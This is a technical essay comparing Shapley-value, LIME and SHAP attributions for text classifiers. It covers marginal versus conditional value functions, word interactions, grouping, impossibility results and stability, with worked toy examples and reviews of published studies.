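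Their numerical evidence is weaker than their argument. They computed both kinds of Shapley value for linear models with three and ten features and measured the errors against a known answer, the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. In a test on smartphone sensor data, they chose four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. The marginal values had smaller errors throughout. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so these tests could hardly have favoured the other kind. The tests also leave out unpredictable behaviour on unrealistic inputs, since a linear model's coefficients determine its output everywhere.

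Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds an argument against the conditional value function. If we knew that word 1 causes word 2, we could count only the order in which word 1 joins first. In the 90% example, this gives 0.5 to word 1 and 0 to word 2. If word 2 caused word 1, we would count only the other order, which gives 0.1 to word 1 and 0.4 to word 2. The conditional Shapley values, 0.3 and 0.2, are the averages of these two results. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach assumes causal links in both directions when there is only a correlation, and calls it fundamentally flawed.

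The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if we read the attributions causally. The conditional value function can also describe how much information each word gives about the classifier's score, without making any claim about causes. Rozenfeld concedes that the marginal value function runs the model on impossible inputs, such as a driver's licence held by someone under 16, but treats this as a practical problem that better methods could at least partly remedy.

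Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), had already shown that the conditional value function can credit features the model doesn't use. According to Janzing and colleagues, they also criticised any value function that averages over data, on grounds of symmetry. Suppose a classifier adds 1 for "excellent" and 1 for "superb", and that the words occur independently, "excellent" in 30% of reviews and "superb" in 2%. The classifier treats the words identically, but in a review that contains both, their marginal attributions are 0.70 and 0.98. Sundararajan and Najmi mostly consider a fixed replacement that counts as absence, which would give each word 1. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal attributions are sensible, because the rarer word does more to set the review apart from the average.

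### The case for the conditional value function

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, hold that v(S) should instead be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest average squared error. The marginal value function does not use the information that the known features give about the others, so on this view it is a poor approximation.

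The conditional distribution is difficult to estimate. Aas and colleagues tried several methods, including one that assumes normally distributed features and one that gives more weight to training examples whose kept features resemble those of the case being explained. In a simulation with ten skewed features and a model made of decision trees, the original KernelSHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.182. A combination of their methods reduced it to 0.199. In a simpler test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, their methods were more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

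The experiments measured accuracy by distance from the exact conditional Shapley values. They therefore show that these methods estimate the conditional values well and that the marginal values are often far from them, but they don't show that the conditional values are the better explanation. Each side in this dispute has run simulations that treat its own definition as the ground truth.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) offer evidence that depends less directly on the definition. (The data manifold is the set of inputs that could plausibly occur.) They generated 10,000 data points, each with 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features were instead noisy readings of the opposite value. They then trained an outlier detector, which classified every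 point correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five features. The marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest, while the conditional explanations failed far less often.

The marginal value function fails because it creates outliers. If it combines some features of a point whose hidden value is 0 with others from a point whose hidden value is 1, the result is an outlier whether or not the original was. This test is fairer than the other two because the way the data were made determines the right answer. It is also an extreme case, since the model only detects unusual inputs. The closest parallel for text is a classifier that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Hiding or replacing words often makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the removal itself is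 evidence for that label. This is less of a problem for a film-review classifier.

Frye and colleagues also trained a model close to f′ in practice. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new model gave the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both models. A company could use such training to pass an audit without changing many decisions.

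The zero marginal value accurately reflects that the second model had almost stopped using the sex column, but we can learn little from it about the model's decisions. The model could still make the same predictions because other columns contain much of the same information. The conditional value can mislead in the opposite direction, because it would give sex some credit in any model whose predictions correlate with sex, even if the correlation came entirely from features that everybody considers legitimate.

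In another experiment, Frye and colleagues predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed closely with the conditional Shapley values of a single model that used all ten features. This agreement is expected because, if a classifier's score equals the true probability of the label, the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the label given the features in S.

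This is also a limitation, because the true probability does not depend on the classifier. Any two perfect classifiers would get identical conditional attributions, even if they worked differently inside and would react differently to unusual texts. Jacovi and Goldberg list as a common assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Using the conditional value function means accepting a version of this assumption for natural inputs.

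### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, proposed a way to choose between the two value functions. As Rozenfeld summarises it, the marginal one is right for explaining the model, and the conditional one for exploring relationships in the data. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still assign importance to body mass index, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. This is useful to a doctor who wants to know what goes with a high predicted risk, but it would mislead an engineer looking for a fault in the model.

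Chen and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2020 paper, likewise recommend both. This seems right, and if so, much of the dispute is about what "explain" means. But the choice still matters, particularly in an audit. Suppose a moderation filter reacts only to insults, and posts that mention a certain religious group contain more insults than average. The conditional value function gives the group's name credit for a post's removal even though the filter ignores the name, while the marginal one gives it none. An auditor who wants to know whether the filter reacts to the name therefore needs the marginal value function. If the question is whether the filter removes posts about the group more often, the auditor needs neither and can compare the filter's average score for posts with and without the name.

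The extreme marginal values for f′ poorly describe how it treats today's texts, but they can be a useful warning to anyone who plans to use it on texts where the two words sometimes occur apart. Such a change is quite common in practice. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues tried the newsgroup classifiers on web pages, which have no message headers.

Another group of methods uses knowledge about causes to divide credit among correlated features. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes join before their effects, as in Rozenfeld's calculation. Causal Shapley values fill in the hidden features according to what an intervention would do in the real world, and Shapley Flow gives credit to the links between features. *cc-Shapley* (2026) is a recent addition. Chen and colleagues object that these methods need a causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which, and that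 hardly anyone has one. For words, it isn't clear what the graph would contain. "Hong" and "Kong" appear together because the writer decided to mention the city, not because one word causes the other.

### Phrases, repeated cues and topics

Words can be correlated in several ways, which affect the attributions differently. The correlation is closest in fixed phrases such as "Hong Kong". Suppose a news classifier gives a score of 1 if "Hong" is present and 0 if it isn't. With a fixed replacement for removed words, "Hong" gets an attribution of 1 and "Kong" gets 0. With the conditional value function, each gets about 0.5, because either word almost guarantees the other. If we remove one word at a time and average over likely substitutes, as Kim and colleagues do, both get close to zero, because a language model will restore either word from its neighbour. All three results describe the same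 classifier correctly, but a reader could easily draw a different conclusion from each heat-map.

Correlated words need not share credit equally. In "waste of time", suppose the classifier uses only "waste". "Of" follows "waste" very often, but few texts with "of" in a given position have "waste" before it. So q is barely larger than p in the formula (q − p)/2, and "of" gets almost no credit. An unused word gets substantial credit from the conditional value function only if it is good evidence for a word the classifier uses.

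Sentiment words are correlated because reviewers who dislike a film tend to say so more than once. If a review calls a film "dull" and "overlong" and the classifier reacts only to "dull", the conditional value function will still give "overlong" some credit, because keeping "overlong" makes it more likely that the hidden positions contain something unfavourable. Even "film", which the toy classifier ignores, would get credit if reviewers who write "film" were generally kinder than those who write "movie".

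Topic words can also be correlated when they are far apart. "Goalkeeper" and "penalty" may occur in different paragraphs of a match report, but each makes the other more likely. The classifier may need only one of them to recognise a sports story.

The conditional value function is also hard to compute for text. Chen and colleagues point out that very few people in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, so looking for exact matches leaves little to average over. The problem is worse for text, because hardly any two reviews share even five words in the same positions. In practice a language model has to supply the hidden words, so the attributions depend on that model too.

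Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, tried both random and conditional replacements on the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier had labelled negative. Both kinds ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, which is plausible, but Lu considers the ranks of "plot" and "but" mostly misleading. One conditional replacement for "plot" was "practice", which was itself strong evidence for the negative label: changing "plot is fun but brief" to "practice is fun but brief" raised the probability of that label from 0.035 to 0.515. Lu concludes that a replacement should be uninformative, meaning that the probability of the label given the replacement should equal the label's overall probability.

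This is a reasonable goal, though a word that is uninformative alone may still be informative in context. The evidence that the original rankings are wrong is weak. Language researchers proposed several rankings, and Lu's "faithful" ranking is the one that scored best in a quantitative test, so it reflects a judgement about what the classifier should do as well as a measurement.

### What LIME and SHAP do by default

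The fixed replacement in SHAP's text software behaves more like the marginal value function than the conditional one. A word that the classifier ignores gets an attribution of zero, at least in an exact calculation, even if it always appears with an important word. The drawback is that the classifier has to score texts in which set phrases are broken up, and an attribution may reflect how it reacts to those texts.

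However, BERT was first trained to predict masked words, so a classifier built on it may partly infer "Hong" from a mask token followed by "Kong". Training on masked texts, as Hase and colleagues recommend, should strengthen this tendency and bring SHAP's attributions closer to the conditional ones, which would give "Kong" credit. In this case the credit would be deserved, because the retrained classifier uses "Kong" when "Hong" is missing.

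LIME also ignores correlations in the collection when it chooses which words to delete, which helps it separate the effects of words that usually occur together. If we fitted a linear model to the newsgroup classifier's scores on real posts instead, "Posting" and "Host" would almost always be present or absent together, so the regression could hardly divide the credit between them. LIME avoids this problem, called collinearity, by creating texts that contain one word without the other. For a text with 30 distinct words, about 34% of samples contain exactly one word of any given pair. Before weighting, the presence of one word still has a correlation of about 0.31 with the presence of another, because samples that lose many words tend to lose both. But this correlation is the same for every pair and far too weak to cause difficulty with 5,000 samples.

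LIME would therefore give "Posting" all the credit if the classifier used only that word. For f′ it would find coefficients of 5 and −4, like baseline Shapley values. The coefficients describe the classifier's response to LIME's samples, including many texts nobody would write. To see whether this matters, a user can check how often the two words occur apart in real texts and how the classifier scores those texts.

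### Does it help to group the words?

When the division of credit between "Hong" and "Kong" is this uncertain, we might give the phrase a single attribution. In the two-word examples, the words' attributions add up to 0.5 for both f and f′, under both the marginal and conditional value functions, although the individual attributions range from −2 to 2.5.

There are two ways to calculate a group's attribution. Aas and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for each feature and add up the values within each group. *groupShapley* (2021) instead treats each group as one player, so its features are either all present or all absent. With this approach, the marginal and conditional value functions give identical results if the groups are independent of one another, because knowing one group reveals nothing about the rest. With a fixed replacement, the total can still differ, as it did for f and f′,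 because the base value is different.

Grouping also prevents correlated features from diluting one another's credit. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, consider a model f = X₁ + X₃, with a third feature, X₂, that is an exact copy of X₃. Suppose each feature is present half the time, X₁ is independent of the others, and all three are present in the case being explained. If we leave X₂ out of the explanation, X₁ and X₃ get 0.5 each. If we include it, the conditional value function still gives X₁ 0.5, but X₂ and X₃ get only 0.25 each. (Sivill and Flach write that both copies would outrank X₁, which doesn't fit this arithmetic.) As a group, the copies get 0.5 again. Similarly, five synonyms for "boring" might together account for most of a review's score, even though none of them is among the ten most important words.

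Grouping features requires a way to choose the groups. Aas and colleagues measure how strongly each pair of features is correlated in the training data and merge the most similar ones step by step. Sivill and Flach test whether the value of two sets of features together differs from the sum of their separate values, and merge them if the difference exceeds a threshold. With the conditional value function, this test responds to correlation in the data as well as to interaction in the model. For text, SHAP computes Owen values using a tree that groups neighbouring tokens. This works for "Hong Kong" but doesn't help with correlated words that are far apart, such as "goalkeeper" and "penalty" in different paragraphs.

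Conditional and marginal values can still give a group very different totals if the groups remain correlated. Aas and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, the conditional values showed the twelfth group raising the predicted risk more than any other group, while the marginal values showed it lowering the risk the most. Aas and colleagues trust the conditional result because of their simulations, but those simulations treated the conditional values as correct.

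Grouping is therefore most useful for fixed phrases and other small sets of words that depend mainly on one another. For someone who wants to clean the newsgroup data, a single number for "Posting" and "Host" is better than two, because if they deleted only the word the classifier currently uses, the next classifier could still use the other. Words related by topic are harder to group. In a match report, almost every content word makes the others a little more likely, so a strict threshold leaves groups that are still correlated with one another, while a loose one merges the whole report into a single group, whose attribution is the classifier's score minus the base value.

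## What can one number per word not express?

In "not bad film", "bad" and "film" both have an exact Shapley value of 0. But deleting "bad" halves the positive score, from 0.8 to 0.4, while deleting "film" has no effect because the classifier ignores it. More samples would not change the Shapley values, because they are calculated exactly.

### Two effects that cancel

The zero for "bad" is the average of two opposite effects. Adding "bad" lowers the predicted probability by 0.4 when the text lacks "not" and raises it by 0.4 when the text contains "not". On the logit scale, the effects are −2.20 and +1.79, which average about −0.2. The exact zero therefore depends on measuring the effects in probabilities, but they mostly cancel on either scale.

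An attribution near zero can mean that a word never affects the score, or that it raises the score in some contexts and lowers it in others. Attributions further from zero can also combine different effects. For example, "not" gets 0.3 because that is the average of the two changes it can make to the score, −0.1 and +0.7.

People read values near zero as "no effect". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that calculated Shapley values for eligibility rules and concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio for survival. That may be true, but it does not follow from the values.

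### A separate number for the pair

The missing information is the interaction between "not" and "bad", which we can calculate from four scores:

v(not, bad) − v(not) − v(bad) + v(no words) = 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8

If each word changed the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other, the result would be zero. In a longer text it can vary with the other words present, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over coalitions:

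I_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither word i nor word j. In the toy example, S is either empty or contains only "film". Each case has a weight of 1/2 and gives 0.8, so the index is 0.8.

The Shapley value divides this interaction of 0.8 equally between the two words, adding 0.4 to each word's own effect. "Bad" gets −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, and "not" gets −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. If we instead report −0.1, −0.4 and 0.8 separately, along with the base value of 0.5, we can reproduce all eight rows of the score table.

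A negative interaction means that two words are partly redundant. Take the classifier that returns 1 if a text contains at least one of three cue words. Once one cue is present, a second adds nothing, so every pair has a negative interaction. How negative depends on the index, because there is also an effect of all three cues together, and the indices distribute it differently. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, collect the formulas, which give these values for a text with all three cues:

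| Index | Each cue | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 1 | −2/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 5/6 | −1/2 | 1 |

Shapley–Taylor assigns each cue the effect of adding it to an empty text, and assigns the rest of the change in score to pairs. Faith-Shap uses the numbers that best fit the classifier's scores under weights like those of KernelSHAP. Both sets of numbers add up to the change in the score, unlike those from the plain interaction index. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap agree on "not bad film" because no effect there involves three words, but they can differ on other texts. Anyone who reports interactions therefore has to name the index, as they would name the summary when reporting attributions.

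### When the attributions describe the classifier fully

Bordt and von Luxburg place these explanations on a single scale in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022). Their n-Shapley Values include effects of groups of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values, with n = 2 they also include effects of pairs, and when n equals the number of features they break the prediction down completely into effects of single features, pairs, triples and so on. Their charts split each feature's bar into these components, so "bad" would appear as bars of −0.4 and +0.4 instead of a gap.

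For a single text, one number per word fully describes the classifier's score only if the words do not interact. Each word then changes the score by the same amount whichever other words are present, so the order in which words are added does not matter and the additive formula is exact for every mask. A linear classifier of word counts meets this condition on the logit scale if we remove words by deleting them, but not on the probability scale. Explaining logits therefore avoids interactions that come only from converting logits to probabilities.

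A complete breakdown into word interactions is rarely practical, because a text with 30 distinct words has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Researchers looking for interactions have to find the few that matter without checking every combination.

### Searching for interactions in long reviews

SPEX searches for interactions between words. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", LIME and SHAP give positive attributions to both "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX reports the double negative as an interaction.

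The method represents the classifier's score as a sum of terms that switch sign. Let s be +1 for a word that is present and −1 for one that is hidden. The toy classifier's score is then

0.45 + 0.15 × s_not + 0.2 × s_not × s_bad

Only three of the eight possible terms have a nonzero coefficient. SPEX assumes that long texts also have few large coefficients, each involving few words. It chooses masks that split the coefficients into groups, and measures only the sum of each group. Since most coefficients are close to zero, many groups contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurement with certain words switched between hidden and present, which flips the sign of that coefficient if an odd number of its words were switched. The pattern of flips identifies the words, and an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication allows for noise from the small coefficients.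 In the experiments, this worked for interactions of up to about five words.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on 160 film reviews and a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small transformer. They hid random sets of words, about half of each review on average, and measured how well each explanation predicted the classifier's score. The table shows the average R², which is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average score.

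| Words in the review | SPEX | Faith-Shap, up to pairs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | too slow | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | too slow | 0.59 | −17.31 |

SPEX improves on LIME, but only moderately. On long reviews, one number per word already reproduces about 60% of the variation in the classifier's output, and SPEX still misses more than a quarter of it. SPEX's perfect result on the shortest reviews is unsurprising, because it ran the classifier at least 16,128 times and a 13-word review has only 8,192 possible masks.

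SHAP's negative figures don't show that its attributions were wrong. In the toy example, the exact Shapley values have an R² of −0.28 on this test. If we keep the same attributions and lower the base value from 0.5 to 0.3, R² rises to 0.36, the best that any additive explanation can achieve there. SHAP's base value has to equal the score of the empty text, which may be far from the average score of half-masked texts. Sampling error in KernelSHAP probably made the published figures worse. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values are meant to add up to the full score, not to predict the scores of masked texts.

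The larger obstacle is the number of runs, which reached 43,008 for the longest reviews. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced it by about a factor of ten for equally accurate explanations. The method relies on a pattern: when a set of inputs has a large interaction, its subsets tend to have large effects too. In 20 sentiment and image-captioning examples, over 80% of the subsets made by removing one member from a set with a top coefficient also had top coefficients. Boosted decision trees learn this pattern well because they can split on one influential word and then on others that matter when it is present. ProxySPEX therefore runs the classifier on random masks, trains the trees to imitate it, and extracts the interactions from the trees, for which about 200 coefficients were enough.

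On reviews of 256 to 512 words and three other datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per feature. The linear model stopped improving as the number of runs grew, so its remaining error came from its linear form, not from a lack of data. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because its R² was negative, but the toy example suggests that this was not a good reason.

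Interactions sometimes lead to a prediction we can check. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct, a small language model, whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model was right only 11.8% of the time. The question ends with a remark that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, which ought to make the correct answer easier. SPEX gave many words in this remark negative effects, whereas SHAP gave mixed values, with positive ones for words around "pulling" and "lever". When Kang and colleagues deleted the remark, accuracy rose to 20.8%. Deletion is the right kind of check, although this result comes from only one prompt.

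Explanations also have to be readable, and Kang and colleagues concede that going through a list of interactions by hand is slow. A simpler option is to treat a phrase as one unit. "Not bad" as a whole then gets 0.3, the sum of −0.1, −0.4 and 0.8, but this single score hides the cancellation and the reason for it. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users choose the groups. Participants in its study found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, one of them SHAP's PartitionExplainer, though this is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

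Explanations that use single words are hard to compare with those that use pairs and phrases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that they contain different numbers of tokens, which affects their scores on the usual tests of faithfulness. For example, removing the top three interactions may delete eight words, while removing the top three words deletes only three.

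### What a reader can infer from the attributions

Most users still see only one number per word. Bilodeau and colleagues asked what someone can infer from such numbers about how a model responds to changes in a feature, such as a loan applicant's credit score. They examined whether someone can tell if increasing the feature would raise or lower the model's output, and if the output changes at all when the feature changes slightly.

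They treated each question as a statistical test in which the user sees the attributions and chooses between two answers. Their theorem shows that, in the worst case over all models the user might be facing, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a higher rate of correct alarms than of false alarms, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin.

The theorem needs several premises:

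- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some baseline inputs have values outside that neighbourhood.
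- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with fairly simple behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. By completeness, the feature's attribution is f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline inputs. Two models can have the same output at x even if one is rising there and the other is falling. We can then change their outputs far from x until their averages are also equal. Both models now have the same attribution, so it can't be used to determine whether a model is rising or falling at x.

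Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem leaves open the possibility that trained models, which are not arbitrary, avoid the problem. They show that in a simple family of one-variable polynomials, with the main coefficient drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

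The theorem does not apply directly to words, because a word cannot increase slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to features with more than a few separate values, but a word that is either present or hidden has only two. However, a similar argument works for a question that people do ask about text, namely whether deleting a word would change the score. In a two-word text, the Shapley value of the first word is

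φ₁ = ½ [ v(1) − v(no words) ] + ½ [ v(1, 2) − v(2) ]

The first bracket is the effect of adding word 1 to an empty text, and the second is the effect of deleting it from the full text. These two effects can vary independently. A word with a given deletion effect can therefore have any attribution, depending on the model's output for the one-word text, at least when outputs are logits, which are unbounded. For example, "bad" and "film" have the same attribution but different deletion effects.

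This argument applies to SHAP with a fixed replacement. The theorem does not apply to LIME, because LIME is not complete, but LIME can fail in the same way. With an infinite bandwidth, it gave "bad" and "film" the same coefficient, −0.133.

Deleting a word and rerunning the classifier is an easy way to answer the deletion question without attributions. Testing every word in a 30-word text takes 31 runs, whereas SHAP's default limit is 500 and LIME uses 5,000. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly once the question is clear, though this can take many runs for numerical features. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to check whether a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels with over 90% sensitivity.

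Sarpong and Commey reply to such criticisms that each failure arises when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, since a Shapley value was never meant to be a deletion effect, but it does less to defend how people use the methods. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers contain claims such as "increasing feature i by one unit would change the prediction by φᵢ units", which no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. They also summarise the theorem too broadly when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and only certain questions.

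### Fair division and users' questions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had made a less formal version of this objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Their mathematical argument is that applying the Shapley value to features brings in properties that people may not expect of an explanation. They also compare Shapley explanations with established accounts of what people want from explanations, and find a mismatch. They advise against using the method except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

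For "not bad film", the three attributions add up correctly, two words that behaved identically would get equal shares, and the word the model ignores gets zero. These axioms ensure a fair division of the 0.3 by which the full text outscores the empty one, but hardly any users ask how to divide that difference. A reader who wants to know whether the review would still count as positive without "bad" can't learn that from these properties.

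This objection holds for any removal rule, so it applies to SHAP with mask tokens as much as to the original definition. The case for LIME does not rest on fairness, but its regression coefficients also differ from what its users want to know.

For text, one example of the exception for narrow settings is a classifier in which words don't interact. A word's Shapley value, the effect of adding it to an empty text and the effect of deleting it from the full text are then all the same number, so users can read the attribution as any of the three. The stronger the interactions, the more it matters which reading they have in mind. We can't assume that interactions are weak in a transformer, though SPEX's results for LIME suggest that an additive explanation captures much of what happens when words are removed from short reviews.

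Some users also want a division of credit. Someone who sorts thousands of reviews by the words that most often push the score up needs a consistent way to share out the total, and the effects of deleting each word do not add up to that total. Suppose a review calls a film both "excellent" and "superb", and the classifier needs only one of the two words. Deleting either word alone would not change the score, but the Shapley value would give each word half the credit.

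### Words that cannot change the label

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares exact Shapley values with a strict, logic-based definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any feature from it breaks that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise.

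Researchers have proved that for some classifiers, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value, a relevant feature gets zero, or both. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to Boolean functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs a case in which an irrelevant feature has the largest value.

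We count a score above 0.5 as positive and let words be deleted but not replaced. In "not bad film", keeping both "not" and "bad" then guarantees the positive label, but keeping only one of them does not. Both words are therefore relevant, and "film" is not. Yet "bad" has a value of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. The 2024 paper also uses cancellation in its proof.

A slightly different classifier shows the reversed ranking. Suppose it returns 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. It labels an empty text positive. It labels a text negative if the text contains "not", "bad" or "overlong", unless the text contains both "not" and "bad". The review is "overlong but not bad", and the classifier ignores "but".

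| Word | Part of an irreducible set? | Shapley value | LIME coefficient, infinite bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | yes | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| bad | yes | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| overlong | no | −1/3 | −2/3 |

The LIME column is calculated as if the text had three words, with the same simplifications as before. "Overlong" does not affect the classifier's output when "not bad" is present, yet both methods give it the largest attribution in absolute value. The problem therefore also affects LIME and SHAP with a fixed replacement, although the published proofs concern a value function that averages over possible inputs.

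It is less obvious whether −1/3 is misleading. "Overlong" turns an otherwise empty text negative, and a reader might want to know that the word can make the classifier's label negative. Huang and Marques-Silva count a word as relevant only if it could affect the guarantee of this label for this text. That definition is reasonable, but "relevant" has other meanings, and Shapley values were not designed to satisfy this one. The proofs also establish that such classifiers exist, but not how common they are in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists the distribution of such functions as a subject for further research.

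The conclusions became more moderate over time. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", along with every tool built on them. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keep the Shapley formula and blame the value function. Their main replacement asks only whether the kept features are sufficient:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the label, and 0 otherwise

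In both examples, this value is 1 when "not" and "bad" are present and 0 otherwise, so the two words get 1/2 each and "film" and "overlong" get 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the results "corrected SHAP scores" and requires a feature's score to be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores should also not depend on the numbers used to represent the labels, so there is no need to choose between probabilities and logits, which give the same label.

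The corrected scores with this value function are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against the label. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also finds that they are at least as hard to compute as earlier versions. For text, the guarantee depends on how the other words may change. If they can only be removed, we can check the guarantee on short texts by running the model on every masked version. If any word can replace them, fixing "not bad" guarantees very little, since a reviewer could surround it with insults. In a 30-word review, the label might be secure only when nearly every word is fixed. Nearly every word would then count as relevant, and a heat-map of relevance would not be much use.

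### Choosing the question before the method

These disputes are easier to follow once we notice that "how important is 'bad'?" has several correct answers:

| Question about "bad" in "not bad film" | How to find out | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the score change without it? | Delete it from the full text | Yes, it would fall by 0.4 |
| How does the classifier react to it alone? | Add it to the empty text | The score falls by 0.4 |
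| What is its share of the total change? | Shapley value | 0 |
| Does its effect depend on "not"? | Interaction | Yes, by 0.8 |
| Does the positive label depend on it? | Find the irreducible sets | Yes |

An auditor who suspects that a moderation filter reacts to a group's name should start by deleting the name and checking whether the output changes, perhaps across many posts. A developer looking for shortcuts can use LIME or SHAP to list candidate words, then confirm them by deletion. If the concern is negation or sarcasm, neither single-word deletion nor LIME and SHAP scores are enough without some measure of how words interact.

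Readers of a published heat-map can work out which question it answers only if its author supplies the details. Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items for this purpose. Applied to SHAP's default explanation of a text classifier, it would look roughly like this:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The classifier and its training data, the label, and whether the numbers are logits or probabilities |
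| Features and display | Tokens, words or phrases, and any rescaling before colouring |
| Reference | The fully masked text |
| Value function | A mask token or an ellipsis in place of hidden tokens |
| Coalitions | Those that the token tree allows |
| Axioms | Local accuracy holds, symmetry does not |
| Approximation | The limit on runs, and which groups remained unsplit |
| Sanity check | Whether the attributions change if the model's parameters or training labels are random |
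| Evidence | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| Known failures | For example, broken phrases and texts unlike the training data |

The first seven items take a few lines to report and would prevent many misreadings. The sanity check is harder for outsiders, who usually can't randomise or retrain someone else's classifier. Sarpong and Commey want readers to be able to judge whether an attribution suits the user's question, but none of the ten items requires the author to state that question. Bilodeau and colleagues' results suggest that the question should come first, because readers of a heat-map that meets all ten requirements may still not know what happens when a word is deleted.

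## Do the explanations stay the same, and do the methods agree?

Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes a measure of stability. If LIME highlights different words when we run it twice on the same text and classifier, at least one of the results must be inaccurate, because both runs estimate the same numbers. If the highlights change after someone retrains the classifier, both results may be right, because they explain different classifiers. If LIME and SHAP highlight different words, that may be because they estimate different quantities.

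### Running the same explanation twice

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text and classifier stay the same. They trained three transformer classifiers on each of three datasets, generated explanations using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples, and compared each with an explanation that used the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms (about 29 tokens long), 82% for short sentences from a gender-bias dataset (11 tokens) and 71.5% for film reviews (230 tokens). Below about 4,000 samples, slight changes in that number considerably altered the explanations of film reviews, whereas short texts needed far fewer samples for stable explanations.

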